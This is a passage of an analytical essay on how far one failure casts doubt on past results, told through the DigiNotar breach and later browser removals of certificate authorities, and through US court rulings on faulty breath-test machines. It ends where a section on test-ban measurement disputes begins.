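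Nobody could show that the list of forgeries was complete. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's certificate authorities. Each server stored its own logs, and the intruder had tampered with logs and deleted database records. For 198 of the 531 forgeries, investigators found a log entry but no certificate, so they had no serial number to revoke. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of these may have come from software errors, but at least one belonged to a forgery, the Google certificate used in Iran. Logging on one server had also stopped for about eight hours on 2 July.

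Fox-IT described how an intruder could have copied the logs and databases, issued some certificates and then restored the copies, leaving no trace. There was no evidence that this had happened, but that didn't rule it out.

A suspicious log entry was good evidence of a forgery, but a clean log was almost no evidence that a server was untouched, because an intruder could have erased the traces.

Fox-IT concluded that even certificates DigiNotar had issued before the break-in were unreliable. The software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one, differing only in its key, and a browser could not distinguish such a copy from the original. As a result, the intruder's five weeks of access in the summer of 2011 cast doubt on certificates dated years earlier.

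Signing a certificate required a private key held in a separate hardware device, and somebody had to activate that key with a smartcard. Several keys had clearly been active throughout, because the servers had been automatically signing lists of revoked certificates. DigiNotar had no record of when most of the cards were in use, but it reported that the card for CCV, an authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops, had been in a vault the whole time. Fox-IT cleared only CCV, on the basis of that report, although the intruder had taken over its server like the others.

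Fox-IT noted that an offline record of when staff inserted and removed the cards could have helped clear other authorities. The hardware device also kept logs, but it erased them whenever it was switched off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store them elsewhere.

### Removal, and an exemption for the Dutch government

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, learned of the forged certificate from Google on 29 August and announced the same day that it would stop trusting DigiNotar's root. *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate* (Nightingale, 2011) explained that the extent of the mis-issuance was not clear. Mozilla made the removal permanent a few days later, and its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gave three reasons. DigiNotar had known about fraudulent certificates for six weeks without notifying Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how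 many fraudulent certificates existed or which sites they targeted. Attackers were already using them on real people.

DigiNotar's silence made the uncertainty worse, because most information about the extent of the break-in had to come from the company itself. On 30 August its parent company, VASCO, said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and that an outside audit in July had found every fraudulent certificate revoked, but that audit had missed the one in use in Iran. Asghari and colleagues note that DigiNotar had also passed its regular audits by well-known accounting firms before the break-in, so its auditors' findings could not reassure anyone either.

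Some of Mozilla's readers thought the removal was unjust. One commented that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that many innocent businesses held DigiNotar certificates. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that an unknown number of forgeries were in circulation and that nobody knew enough to block only those. He argued that keeping DigiNotar would endanger far more people than removing it would harm, and that no authority has a right to a place in Firefox. In a comment on the earlier announcement, a reader who identified himself as Iranian wrote that a forged certificate could lead to prison or torture for thousands of people like him.

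Veditz's argument depends on the scope being unknown. With a complete list of the forged certificates, Mozilla could have protected the Iranians without affecting the Dutch businesses. The complaint about process is harder to answer. *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, 2023) treats the certificate system as private governance. In DigiNotar's case, a handful of software companies could put an authority out of business without a hearing.

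The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt its certificates, which DigiNotar issued under the state's own root. The government's computer emergency team said that DigiNotar issued these certificates independently of its other work and that, in the team's assessment, they were not compromised. Mozilla agreed at first, though Veditz wrote that he had doubts.

The exemption was too narrow. In *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, Mozilla developer gerv reported that the Dutch government had two roots but the software exempted only one, so some government websites were failing. Colleagues wrote a patch to widen the exemption. One of them objected to a comment in the code, "By request of the Dutch government", because it suggested that Mozilla had given in to pressure.

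By then, evidence was undermining the government's assurance. On 2 September, Fox-IT's early results indicated that the intruder had also breached the server for government certificates. DigiNotar's certificate servers were supposed to operate independently, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and a weak password gave access to all of them. Prins reported that the logs on the government server looked intact, but two serial numbers there matched no known certificate, and he could not rule out that they were forgeries. According to the final report, the eight-hour gap in logging was on this same server.

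Dutch television announced an extra news broadcast for one o'clock that night. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013) describes the interior minister reading a statement that the internet was no longer safe. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and moved to take over its operations. Mozilla dropped the exemption, and on 20 September a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

The government moved more slowly than the browsers. Its own DigiNotar certificates stayed in force until 28 September. The tax administration kept some longer, after adding other security measures and accepting the small risk that remained. It could do this because it knew exactly what it used the certificates for, whereas a browser maker has to choose one rule for every site its users might visit.

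### Comodo, five months earlier

In March 2011 an intruder had also obtained forged certificates from Comodo, one of the largest authorities. Fox-IT found a script on DigiNotar's server containing the same signature phrase that investigators had found after the Comodo breach, so the same person or group was probably behind both. Yet Mozilla only blocked the forged certificates and left Comodo in the root store.

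Mozilla said it treated Comodo differently because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it at once. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla gave more detail in *google.com certificate issued by DigiNotar and used by Iran government?*, a discussion that van Brouwershaven (2011) started. She wrote that in earlier incidents, authorities had caught the problem and revoked any bad certificates within hours, and had immediately told Mozilla the exact extent of the problem. Mozilla could therefore block the forged certificates and keep trusting the rest, which it could not do with DigiNotar.

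Many readers wanted Comodo removed too. One suspected that browser makers had singled out DigiNotar because it was too small to sue them. Another replied that removing an authority that had owned up would teach the others to keep quiet.

The two cases cannot settle this argument, because Comodo was larger than DigiNotar as well as more candid. According to figures that Asghari and colleagues cite, a single Comodo signing certificate had directly signed 85,440 website certificates, and the intermediates under it were responsible for another 120,000 domains. Removing Comodo would have broken a noticeable part of the web. Mozilla may have kept it because the scope of its breach was known, because removal would have disrupted too many sites, or for both reasons. Later cases are needed to tell these reasons apart.

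### Removal by cut-off date

Symantec was the first very large authority to lose browsers' trust. In early 2017 an outside researcher reported a small number of improper certificates, and Google began to investigate. The number in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years, because Symantec had not properly supervised the partner companies it let issue certificates. Symantec insisted that only the original 127 were faulty, and nobody had shown that criminals were using any of the certificates.

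Google chose to phase Symantec out. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped accepting the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Meanwhile Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements. Mozilla planned a similar schedule, but in October 2018 it postponed the last step because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites still hadn't replaced their certificates.

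The phase-out gave Symantec's customers time, but they still had to replace certificates that had not yet expired. Browser makers have since found a gentler method. They pick a date, refuse any certificate the authority issues after it, and accept earlier ones until they expire. Website operators can then change authorities at their next renewal.

It is hard to know when an authority issued a certificate. In 2011, Mozilla let Firefox users override the warning for DigiNotar certificates dated before 1 July of that year, but not for later ones. A participant in van Brouwershaven's discussion objected that the date came from the organization Mozilla had just stopped trusting. An authority could get around a cut-off by backdating its certificates.

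Chrome now relies on a date that the authority does not control. It requires website certificates to carry signed timestamps from public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, and compares the earliest timestamp with the cut-off. A backdated certificate would still carry a timestamp from the day it entered the log.

Google used this method in 2024 against Entrust, a long-established American authority, although nobody had broken into it. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) cited a pattern of concerning behaviour in six months of public incident reports. Chrome would refuse Entrust certificates first logged after 11 November 2024. Google (2024) explained that a website could delay the change by getting a new Entrust certificate before that date, but would eventually have to find another authority. Google also gave administrators a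 setting that simulated the cut-off so they could see what would break.

Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary were next. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited patterns of behaviour over the previous year that showed a "loss of integrity". Chrome would reject certificates that either authority issued after 31 July 2025, two months after the announcement. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) described the news as not very surprising, given the long history of authorities failing to learn.

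In these cases Google no longer expected the authorities to handle problems well, but it had no particular reason to think that their existing certificates were forgeries. A cut-off date suits that situation, but it would not have helped in Iran, where the dangerous certificate already existed and would have stayed valid until July 2013.

Cut-off dates have become so routine that they no longer imply a scandal. In *Google Chrome Root Removal*, DigiCert told customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on 1 July 2026 because Google wants authorities to use separate roots for websites. Certificates issued before then would remain trusted until they expired.

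### eMudhra in 2026

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported that the private keys of eight intermediate authorities at eMudhra, an Indian company, were effectively public. eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out from the published certificates, in less than a second according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026). Wayne proved this by signing "We have a problem here" with each key.

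This was worse than DigiNotar in one respect, because the 2011 intruder had to break into a guarded network, whereas for a year and a half anyone who spotted the flaw could have used eMudhra's keys from home. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) notes that six of the eight keys could sign certificates for any website and the other two were for signing software.

Yet the scope was much easier to establish, at least for browsers. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the public logs contained no certificates from these intermediates since their creation in April 2025. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari require logging and would have rejected an unlogged forgery, so attackers could not have used the keys against people browsing with them. The logs were reliable evidence because other organizations kept them, whereas the intruder at DigiNotar controlled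 the company's own logs. However, many other programs do not check the public logs, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against those.

Browser makers could also act more precisely than in 2011. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight keys on the day of the report, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that the block reached Chrome users without a browser update or restart. If browsers had removed only eMudhra's root, the forgeries would still have passed through the root of a second authority, Sectigo, which had also vouched for the six website intermediates. Sectigo, the new name of Comodo's certificate business, has again kept its place in the root stores.

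The rest of eMudhra's certificates were harder to judge. Chrome removed the root above the eight intermediates, but a second eMudhra root remained. In November, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said that eMudhra's answers to questions about how it handled its keys had not convincingly proved that the danger went no further. Chrome would therefore refuse certificates under the second root if they were first logged after 16 November, and continue to accept earlier ones. eMudhra had already announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business.

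Here the browser makers responded to known damage with an immediate block and to suspected damage with a cut-off date. This still disrupted websites that were not at fault. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reported eMudhra's initial estimate that about 30,000 certificates would need replacing. The incident record in Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government sites would no longer load.

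### Are large authorities too big to remove?

By one argument, a browser maker might rationally remove a small certificate authority but keep a large one after identical failures. Let H be the expected harm to users if the browser keeps a doubtful authority, c the loss to each website whose certificate stops working, and N the number of such websites. Removing the authority at once is worthwhile only if H is greater than c × N. Any authority can vouch for any site, so a forger who controls a small authority can do as much harm as one who controls a large one, and H is roughly the same for both. N is greater for the large authority, which makes removing it harder to justify.

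In the early 2010s, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo had issued about three-quarters of the certificates in use on the public web. In March 2013, 26 per cent of all valid certificates depended on a single GoDaddy signing certificate. If browsers had suddenly removed it, visitors to a quarter of the sites with encrypted connections would have seen a warning page.

Asghari and colleagues compared the known breaches and observed that the larger authorities had suffered less afterwards than DigiNotar. They found a concentrated market with very large price differences and little price competition, although they had expected cheap authorities to undercut careful ones, since customers can't see how secure an authority is and one certificate works as well as another. The market leaders seemed to benefit from the status quo. If customers believe that browsers will never dare to remove a big authority,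 they have a reason to pay more for its certificates, and those sales make it even bigger.

Verisign is the most troubling of their examples. Hackers broke into the company in 2010, but the public found out only in February 2012, when Reuters noticed a disclosure to investors. A former technology chief told Reuters that Verisign probably could not assess the damage accurately after so long. The case resembles DigiNotar's in its silence and unknown scope, though browsers did not remove Verisign. One difference is that Symantec, which had bought Verisign's certificate business in 2010, said there was no indication that the breach had involved the certificate systems.

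The later removals provide a better test.

| Authority | Among the largest? | How far the failure reached | What browser makers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Yes | A limited set of forgeries, by Comodo's own account | Blocked the forgeries, kept the authority |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | No | Unknown, with an attack under way | Removed it within days |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Yes | In dispute: 127 certificates or at least 30,000 | Removed it in stages |
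| Entrust, 2024 | No | No break-in, but doubts about future conduct | Set a cut-off date |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | No | No break-in, but doubts about future conduct | Set a cut-off date |
| eMudhra, 2026 | No | Eight known keys, with others in doubt | Blocked the keys and removed one root, set a cut-off date for the other |

Symantec is the counterexample, because browsers removed it even though it was among the three largest authorities. Anyone who had paid extra for a Symantec certificate to guard against disruption had to replace it. Symantec's size did slow the removal, which took more than a year, and Mozilla hesitated at the end.

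Giving notice reduces c in the formula. Suppose H is 1,000,000 and a sudden removal costs each website 10, in the same units. Removal is then worthwhile only for authorities with fewer than 100,000 websites. If operators can switch at their next renewal, and this lowers the cost to 0.5 each, the limit rises to 2 million. But users remain exposed to some of H in the meantime. Google could accept this with Symantec because there was no sign of an attack, whereas with DigiNotar the harm was happening every day.

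Size also matters under Google's policy, which Dickson quotes, because an authority must provide value to Chrome's users that exceeds the risk of keeping it. An authority that serves millions of websites provides more of that value than one that serves a few thousand, so Google would presumably accept more risk before removing it.

No browser maker has yet tried to remove an authority as large as today's largest. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that has issued free certificates since 2015, has a larger share of the web than Symantec had. Its certificates renew automatically, so many of its customers could probably switch more easily than Symantec's did. But if its keys leaked, browser makers might have hours to act rather than months. A cut-off date that spared existing certificates would work only if the public logs could show which of them were genuine.

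### What fell and what survived

DigiNotar ceased to exist within a month of its exposure. Its competitors stayed in the root stores, and browsers went on checking certificates as before. Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that the affair had eroded the public's trust in the certificate system as a whole. Several of Mozilla's readers called the system broken, wanted a replacement, and asked about Perspectives and Convergence, two experimental projects in which independent "notaries" would help a browser judge a site's certificate. Veditz answered that Mozilla was watching both with interest but had no plans to build either into Firefox.

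Replacing DigiNotar was mostly a nuisance for websites. Eindhoven's online tax desk had a certificate from another authority by 5 September, two days after the minister's broadcast. Others were slower, and a contributor to Mozilla's discussion pointed out that the Dutch secret service was still using DigiNotar. If the browser makers had given up certificates altogether, their users would have had no way to tell a real bank's website from a fake one. The browser makers could do without any particular authority, at least with enough notice, but they had nothing ready to replace the whole system.

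## How far one fault reaches into past results: breath tests in court

Because convictions don't expire, a court that loses confidence in a breath-testing machine has to decide which of the machine's past results to discard. A browser maker that loses confidence in a certificate authority can refuse its new certificates and wait for the old ones to expire. Nobody can repeat a breath test on the original sample, so judges have to work from whatever records remain from the machine and the people responsible for it.

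Since 2006, American courts have repeatedly had to decide how many past breath test results to discard because of a fault. They have discarded anywhere from none to tens of thousands, and the number depended little on how badly the machines measured alcohol.

### How the machine arrives at a number

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. An evidential breath tester, the kind of machine whose results go to court, usually measures it with infrared light. Alcohol absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so the machine shines light through a chamber of breath and records how much gets through. If I₀ is the light that passes through clean air and I is the light that passes through the breath, the alcohol concentration is

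C = ln(I₀/I) / (k × L)

where L is the distance the light travels and k is how strongly alcohol absorbs it.

Calibration sets k × L for each machine. A technician feeds in a gas or vapour of known strength and adjusts the machine until the reading matches. If the technician sets k × L 10 per cent too low, every later reading is about 11 per cent too high, and a driver at 0.075 gets a reading of 0.083, over the usual American limit of 0.08.

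Software turns the light signal into a number, checks whether the driver blew hard and long enough, and rejects tests whose readings disagree. A programming error affects every machine running that version of the software, while a calibration error usually affects one machine, or all the machines that one careless person looks after.

Many machines also run checks during each test. *State of Washington v. Austin River Keller* (Gordon McCloud, 2024), a Washington Supreme Court ruling, describes that state's procedure. The machine must read zero on clean air before and after each of the driver's two breaths. Between the breaths it measures a standard of known strength, and the result must fall between 0.072 and 0.088. This control test should expose a badly calibrated machine, as long as the standard has the strength the machine is set up for.

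### Asking for the source code

Defendants cannot question a breath-test machine in court as they can a police officer. In 2006 a Minnesota driver, Dale Underdahl, asked for the complete source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN to find out whether the software had affected the test result. State officials resisted, lost in the state Supreme Court in 2007 and handed over the code. Other drivers' lawyers then routinely made the same request, and judges granted it in more than 4,200 cases.

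The Supreme Court eventually assigned the whole dispute to one trial judge. Anderson (2012) describes the hearing in *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings*. The code filled more than 1,113 printed pages. A company the drivers had hired to analyse it concluded that the machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed. The drivers continued their challenge with other experts. One, who had spent six and a half hours with the code, testified that the machine's self-tests were too limited and that it could not detect interference from mobile phones. Another objected that it reported no margin of error. The state's experts answered that the alleged flaws in self-testing and interference detection did not make the readings inaccurate.

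The drivers were right about one fault, a fail-safe in one version of the software that could label an adequate breath a "deficient sample" if the driver blew extremely hard. This mattered because Minnesota law treats failure to give an adequate sample as a refusal to take the test. The judge ruled that numerical readings were reliable, but that courts should reject "deficient sample" reports from that version unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused them. The state Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012, with three justices dissenting.

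New Jersey had been through a similar dispute over a different machine, the Alcotest 7110. Outside experts examined its code and found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court accepted the machine as generally reliable and ordered the error corrected.

The two reviews of the code narrowed the doubt about breath test results without discrediting breath testing. Before the code was disclosed, a hidden error might have affected any reading in the state. Afterwards, the courts could identify the kind of result that an error affected and let the other results stand. Code reviewers can miss errors, though, and the Minnesota drivers' experts disagreed about what they had found. The remedy was also slow, since six years passed between Underdahl's request and the final ruling.

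Courts elsewhere are still deciding how much access to give defendants to breath-test machines. In August 2026, Ireland's High Court found "no error" in a ruling that defendants may apply to inspect the country's Evidenser machines fully, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026). McCarthaigh (2026), in *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted drink-driver to examine breathalyser*, reported that the decision could affect dozens of other cases.

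### One officer's calibrations in New Jersey

Ten years after *Chun*, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered a fault in the calibration of the same machines. Marc Dennis, a state police sergeant, had calibrated breath testers in five counties. Prosecutors charged him with skipping a required temperature measurement and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure.

The measurement matters because New Jersey calibrated its machines with vapour from an alcohol solution kept at about 34 degrees Celsius. The solution gives off roughly 6 or 7 per cent less alcohol for each degree it cools. A machine calibrated to that weaker vapour as though it were at full strength will read too high for every driver. The procedure therefore called for a thermometer with accuracy traceable to the national standard.

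In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court threw out the results from the machines that Dennis had calibrated, on which the state had listed 20,667 people as tested. State lawyers argued that the equipment's other temperature sensors made the extra thermometer unnecessary, but the court held that they had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence. It did not find that the readings were wrong. Dennis had probably calibrated some of the machines correctly, but the proof was his own signature, and no one could measure the temperature of a solution he had used years before.

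### Withheld worksheets in Massachusetts

Massachusetts began using a newer machine, the Dräger Alcotest 9510, in 2011. A small office in the state police laboratory certified every machine each year. *Commonwealth v. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), a ruling by the state's highest court, describes how that office lost the courts' confidence in two stages.

In February 2017, a judge ruled on a joint challenge to the machine by hundreds of drivers. The judge found that the machine could produce reliable results, but that the office had no written procedure for certifying it until September 2014. Staff had passed on the method by "word of mouth around the lab". The judge therefore presumed that results from machines certified before then were unreliable. Prosecutors could still use such a result if they showed that the particular machine had been properly calibrated. Results from machines certified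 under the written procedure remained admissible.

Six months later, an employee of the office testified in one of the cases that prosecutors were trying to rescue. It emerged that the office had not disclosed worksheets showing that the machine in that case had failed certification tests. At about the same time, the drivers' lawyers obtained hundreds of similar worksheets through a freedom-of-information request. The office had earlier sent the court a disc with more than 2,000 worksheets, only a few of which showed failures, and the laboratory's lawyer had said the set was complete.

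A failed worksheet does not prove that a driver got a wrong reading. The office's practice was to set a failing machine aside, retest it later, and send it to the manufacturer if it failed twice, so a failure could be a sign that the checks were working. But the drivers needed those records to argue about the machines' reliability, and the first ruling had relied on an incomplete set. State investigators found that the office's supervisor had told scientists to leave failed worksheets out of what they sent to lawyers, reasoning that nobody had asked for them. The investigators also found that the office had disregarded court orders and had been withholding evidence since before the joint case began.

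In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that no breath test result from June 2011 to 18 April 2019 could be used in any new trial. The ruling affected about 27,000 defendants. Their convictions were not automatically overturned, but those who sought to withdraw a guilty plea or get a new trial no longer had to prove misconduct in their own case.

The two Massachusetts rulings are close to a controlled comparison because both involved the same machine and the same office. Poor calibration practice had put a little over three years of results in doubt, but prosecutors could still get individual results admitted. After the concealment came to light, the excluded period grew to almost eight years and prosecutors could no longer do so.

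### Truncating instead of rounding in Washington

Washington used the same model of breath tester as Massachusetts. The machine takes two breath samples and measures each with both infrared light and an electrochemical cell, which gives four readings. All four must lie within 10 per cent of their mean, because a wider spread suggests that some of the alcohol came from the driver's mouth rather than the lungs.

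A state regulation required officials to round the mean to four decimal places before calculating the permitted range. The machine instead truncated it, dropping every digit after the fourth decimal place, as the state had requested in its purchasing specification. The state police appear not to have acted on the mismatch until June 2021, when they wrote to prosecutors about it.

Truncating the mean instead of rounding it usually has no effect. Readings of 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.084 have a mean of 0.08325, which truncates to 0.0832 and rounds to 0.0833. The regulation then multiplies the mean by 0.9 and 1.1 and truncates each result to three decimals. Both means give a permitted range of 0.074 to 0.091, and the test is valid because all four readings fall within it.

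It takes some searching to find a set of readings that gives a different answer:

| Readings of 0.073, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.090 (mean 0.08225) | Machine: truncate | Regulation: round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean to four decimals | 0.0822 | 0.0823 |
| Lower limit | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Upper limit | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Valid test? | Yes | No, because 0.073 is too low |

The choice changes the lower limit for only about one possible mean in twenty, and even then it matters only if the driver's lowest reading falls exactly on the old limit. The state police checked 81,000 tests and found none that the machine had accepted but the regulation would have rejected. The choice affects only whether the four alcohol readings agree closely enough to count, not the readings themselves.

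Austin Keller, who had driven into a ditch in Kitsap County in 2020, had readings of 0.116 and 0.117. Their mean was exactly 0.1165, so rounding could not have changed it. Keller's lawyers argued that the machine did not comply with the rule, not that its readings were inaccurate. In June 2022 the county's judges agreed and suppressed the machine's results in every drink-driving case before them. They were particularly critical of the state toxicologist, who had written the rule. According to Kitsap Daily News, they wrote that she had known for over a decade that the machine did not comply.

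In 2015 the toxicologist had also declared, under penalty of perjury, that every approved machine followed the regulation, a statement the Washington Supreme Court called false. State officials used the declaration in thousands of hearings about suspending drivers' licences.

The court nevertheless reversed the county's ruling in April 2024. Gordon McCloud explained that the regulation required the calculation but did not require the machine to do it or set a time for it. An expert could use the four readings on the printout to calculate and round the mean in front of the jury. The court contrasted this with earlier cases in which judges had rightly excluded results, for example because an officer had not watched the driver for 15 minutes before the test or because nobody had certified a thermometer. The state could not do those things after the test.

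### The wrong gas in Minnesota

Minnesota replaced the Intoxilyzer with the DataMaster, which carries a cylinder of gas for its control test. An officer who changes the cylinder has to enter the new gas's alcohol concentration. In 2025 Chuck Ramsay, a defence lawyer, was working on two cases from Aitkin County and noticed that the control was wrong. Ramsay told MPR News, in *Attorney who flagged faulty breathalyzers* (2025), that the paperwork showed an officer changing the cylinder, but the officer's body camera showed that this had not happened. The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's laboratory confirmed the error. By Ramsay's account, it said that all 73 tests run with that control were invalid and that its scientists could not vouch for any of them in court.

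More errors soon turned up in other counties. Officers had entered the wrong data in some machines. In others, they had fitted the wrong type of cylinder, one made for portable roadside testers, according to Star Tribune's *Where does DWI enforcement stand in Minnesota*. On 10 October the bureau suspended all 220 machines in the state until police had checked the cylinder data in each, as it announced in *BCA orders immediate statewide inspection of DWI testing instruments* (2025). Earlier that day the Hennepin County sheriff's office had insisted that its machines had no problem, according to Star Tribune's *BCA says it’s suspending statewide use of alcohol breath machines*, but the bureau's announcement listed 38 doubtful cases there.

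The next Monday the bureau put the total at 276 cases, in a year when Minnesota had run about 15,000 tests. In *Minnesota BCA identifies more cases impacted by breathalyzer errors* (2025), Ramsay told FOX 9 that the machines had been in use for about 13 years and that nobody knew how many past results were bad. Drew Evans, the bureau's head, replied that a data-entry error did not necessarily make a result wrong.

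Evans had a point, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a cylinder contains gas at 0.078, an officer enters 0.082, and the machine passes its control test if it measures within 0.005 of the number entered. If it measures 0.079, it would have passed with the correct number too, so the mistake did no harm. But if it measures 0.086, about 10 per cent above the true value, it passes only because the officer entered the wrong number.

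Comparing the measured value with the true strength of the gas is enough to tell these two situations apart. The laboratory repeated the comparison for every test it had identified. On 31 October, in *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate* (2025), the bureau announced that all the control tests had been within the permitted margins and that the drivers' results were therefore accurate. It also barred police officers from changing the cylinders.

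The recalculation is good evidence if the laboratory knew which gas was in each machine. That assumption is its weakest point, because the Aitkin County paperwork recorded a cylinder change that had not happened. The laboratory was also checking its own programme's results, weeks after telling Ramsay that it could not defend 73 of them. The reversal may only mean that the laboratory had not yet done the arithmetic when it told him this. Before the recalculation, Ramsay had argued that the results were "unsupportable in court" and that a scientist who swore to their accuracy would be committing perjury.

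The number of doubtful tests also continued to rise. The county figures in the bureau's *DataMaster updates* (2025) add up to 455 by 6 November, including 63 found after the bureau announced that the tests it had identified by then were accurate. The inspection covered only the cylinders in the machines that autumn, so by itself it could not show what officers had entered years earlier for cylinders they had since replaced, which was Ramsay's larger worry.

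The Aitkin County prosecutor dropped the case against Ramsay's client. The state attorney general also asked a judge to overturn a licence revocation, according to XPR Media's *Minnesota Attorney’s Discovery Triggers Statewide Shutdown of DWI Breath Testing Program*.

### What set the scope

| Episode | Fault | How it came out | Results in doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2006–2012 | Alleged software errors | Drivers won access to the code | More than 4,200 cases with access to the code | Numbers upheld; some "deficient sample" reports rejected |
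| New Jersey, *Chun*, 2008 | Software error with a third breath | Experts reviewed the code | Potentially any test with a third breath | Machine upheld, correction ordered |
| New Jersey, *Cassidy*, 2018 | Calibration step allegedly skipped and falsely certified | Criminal charges against the officer | 20,667 people | Results excluded |
| Massachusetts, *Hallinan*, 2023 | No written calibration procedure until 2014; failed worksheets withheld | Testimony and a records request | About 27,000 defendants | Results excluded |
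| Washington, *Keller*, 2024 | Machine truncated where the rule said round | Letter from the state police | Tens of thousands of printouts | Usable if an expert redoes the calculation |
| Minnesota, 2025 | Wrong data or wrong gas in the control test | Defence lawyer compared records with video | 276 cases, later 455 | Laboratory recalculated the first group and declared them accurate |

The software faults did the least damage, even though identical code ran on every machine in the state. Experts could read the same code years later and determine which results an error would affect. In Washington nobody needed the code, because the printout contained everything necessary to repeat the calculation.

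Calibration faults led courts to discard more results. A person calibrates the machine on a particular day, and if the record is missing or false, nobody can reconstruct what was done. The problem with the gas cylinders in Minnesota was also a kind of calibration fault, but the laboratory could recalculate the results because the machines had stored their control measurements.

Concealment widened the scope further in Massachusetts, because the hidden worksheets would have helped to separate good results from bad. The office that had hidden them was also the only place to get them. Investigators had faced a similar problem with DigiNotar's altered logs. In Washington, by contrast, every reading could still be checked despite an official's false declaration, because the drivers' four readings were on paper, outside the toxicologist's control.

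Concealment therefore seems to have determined how many past results were lost only where it left no way to check them. The kind of fault mattered mainly because some faults leave better evidence than others. Washington and Massachusetts used the same model of machine, but Washington kept its results while Massachusetts lost nearly eight years of them, so the model can't have been decisive.

This conclusion rests on a handful of cases under different laws. New Jersey's court demanded clear and convincing evidence, while Minnesota's judge in the source-code dispute asked only whether the machine was more likely than not to be reliable. With the standards reversed, both might have ruled differently. The Massachusetts court excluded results partly because it held that the state had denied drivers a fair hearing. A court may reasonably discard an accurate reading when the government has cheated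 to defend it, so the 27,000 is a poor measure of how many readings anyone had reason to think inaccurate.

Massachusetts prosecutors who lose a breath result can still convict a driver by showing that alcohol impaired the person's ability to drive. Lindsey Hallinan, whose reading was 0.23, had slurred speech and could not complete any of the roadside tests. Keller had passed most of them, and the trial judge thought there was too little other evidence to convict. Washington's licensing department depended even more on test results, because it cannot suspend a licence at such a hearing without one.

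### Do courts understate the faults?

Defence lawyers can argue that the courts in Minnesota and Washington upheld the results because the alternative was too disruptive. Courts value finality, the principle that a settled case should stay settled, and they would have to deal with thousands of reopened cases if they admitted that a machine was unreliable. On this view, the rulings are weak evidence of how many results the fault actually affected.

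Some laws favour breath test evidence. Minnesota admits results from an approved machine without requiring an expert to vouch for it. Washington's legislature said in 2004 that it wanted to reduce the delays caused by challenges to breath tests. According to FOX 9's *Reliability of breathalyzer tests questioned*, a judge in Ramsey County, Minnesota, found that individual results were "not reliable" under the normal rules of evidence but admitted them anyway because of a statute. But in another Minnesota county, a judge returned a driver's licence after concluding that measurement error could bring the reading below 0.08.

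Courts can also put the burden of missing evidence on the driver. Derek Knapp, who lost a licence in Minnesota after a breath test, argued that officers had not watched properly for the 15 minutes before the test, when a burp or a drink can leave alcohol in the mouth. Ede (2025), writing for the state's Court of Appeals, held that an imperfect observation period did not justify rejecting the result without evidence that something had happened to affect it. Drivers may find that evidence hard to supply, since the observation was meant to record it. The state's Supreme Court agreed to decide who must show that the observation was proper, according to its *En Banc Calendar* (2026) for January. Bill Keller (2026) reported in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* that the court issued a ruling in November that will change how Minnesota courts decide whether to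 admit breath tests.

Finality is nevertheless a poor explanation for the pattern in the table. The source-code dispute in Minnesota and the rounding dispute in Washington mainly concerned open cases, so the courts had few settled convictions to protect. Courts threw out the results in New Jersey and Massachusetts, where large numbers of drivers had already been convicted. The judges in Minnesota and Washington may have wanted to avoid a lot of extra work, but they also had specific evidence that the numbers were sound, including some from the drivers' own analysts in Minnesota.

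The objection is more convincing for faults that never reach a judge. Hallinan's lawyer told her the breath result made the case unwinnable, so she admitted the facts within weeks of her 2013 arrest and never asked for the machine's records. A trial judge later refused to let her withdraw the admission because she could not connect the office's misconduct to her own test. When the state's highest court overturned that decision, her two years of probation and licence suspension had been over for more than seven years.

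## Ambiguous measurements: test-ban disputes between governments

In the breath-test cases, a judge decided which readings counted, and prosecutors and drivers were bound by the decision. Governments that disagree about a measurement usually have no judge they both accept. Each can interpret the same data differently, and the accuser may have reasons to want the treaty to fail.

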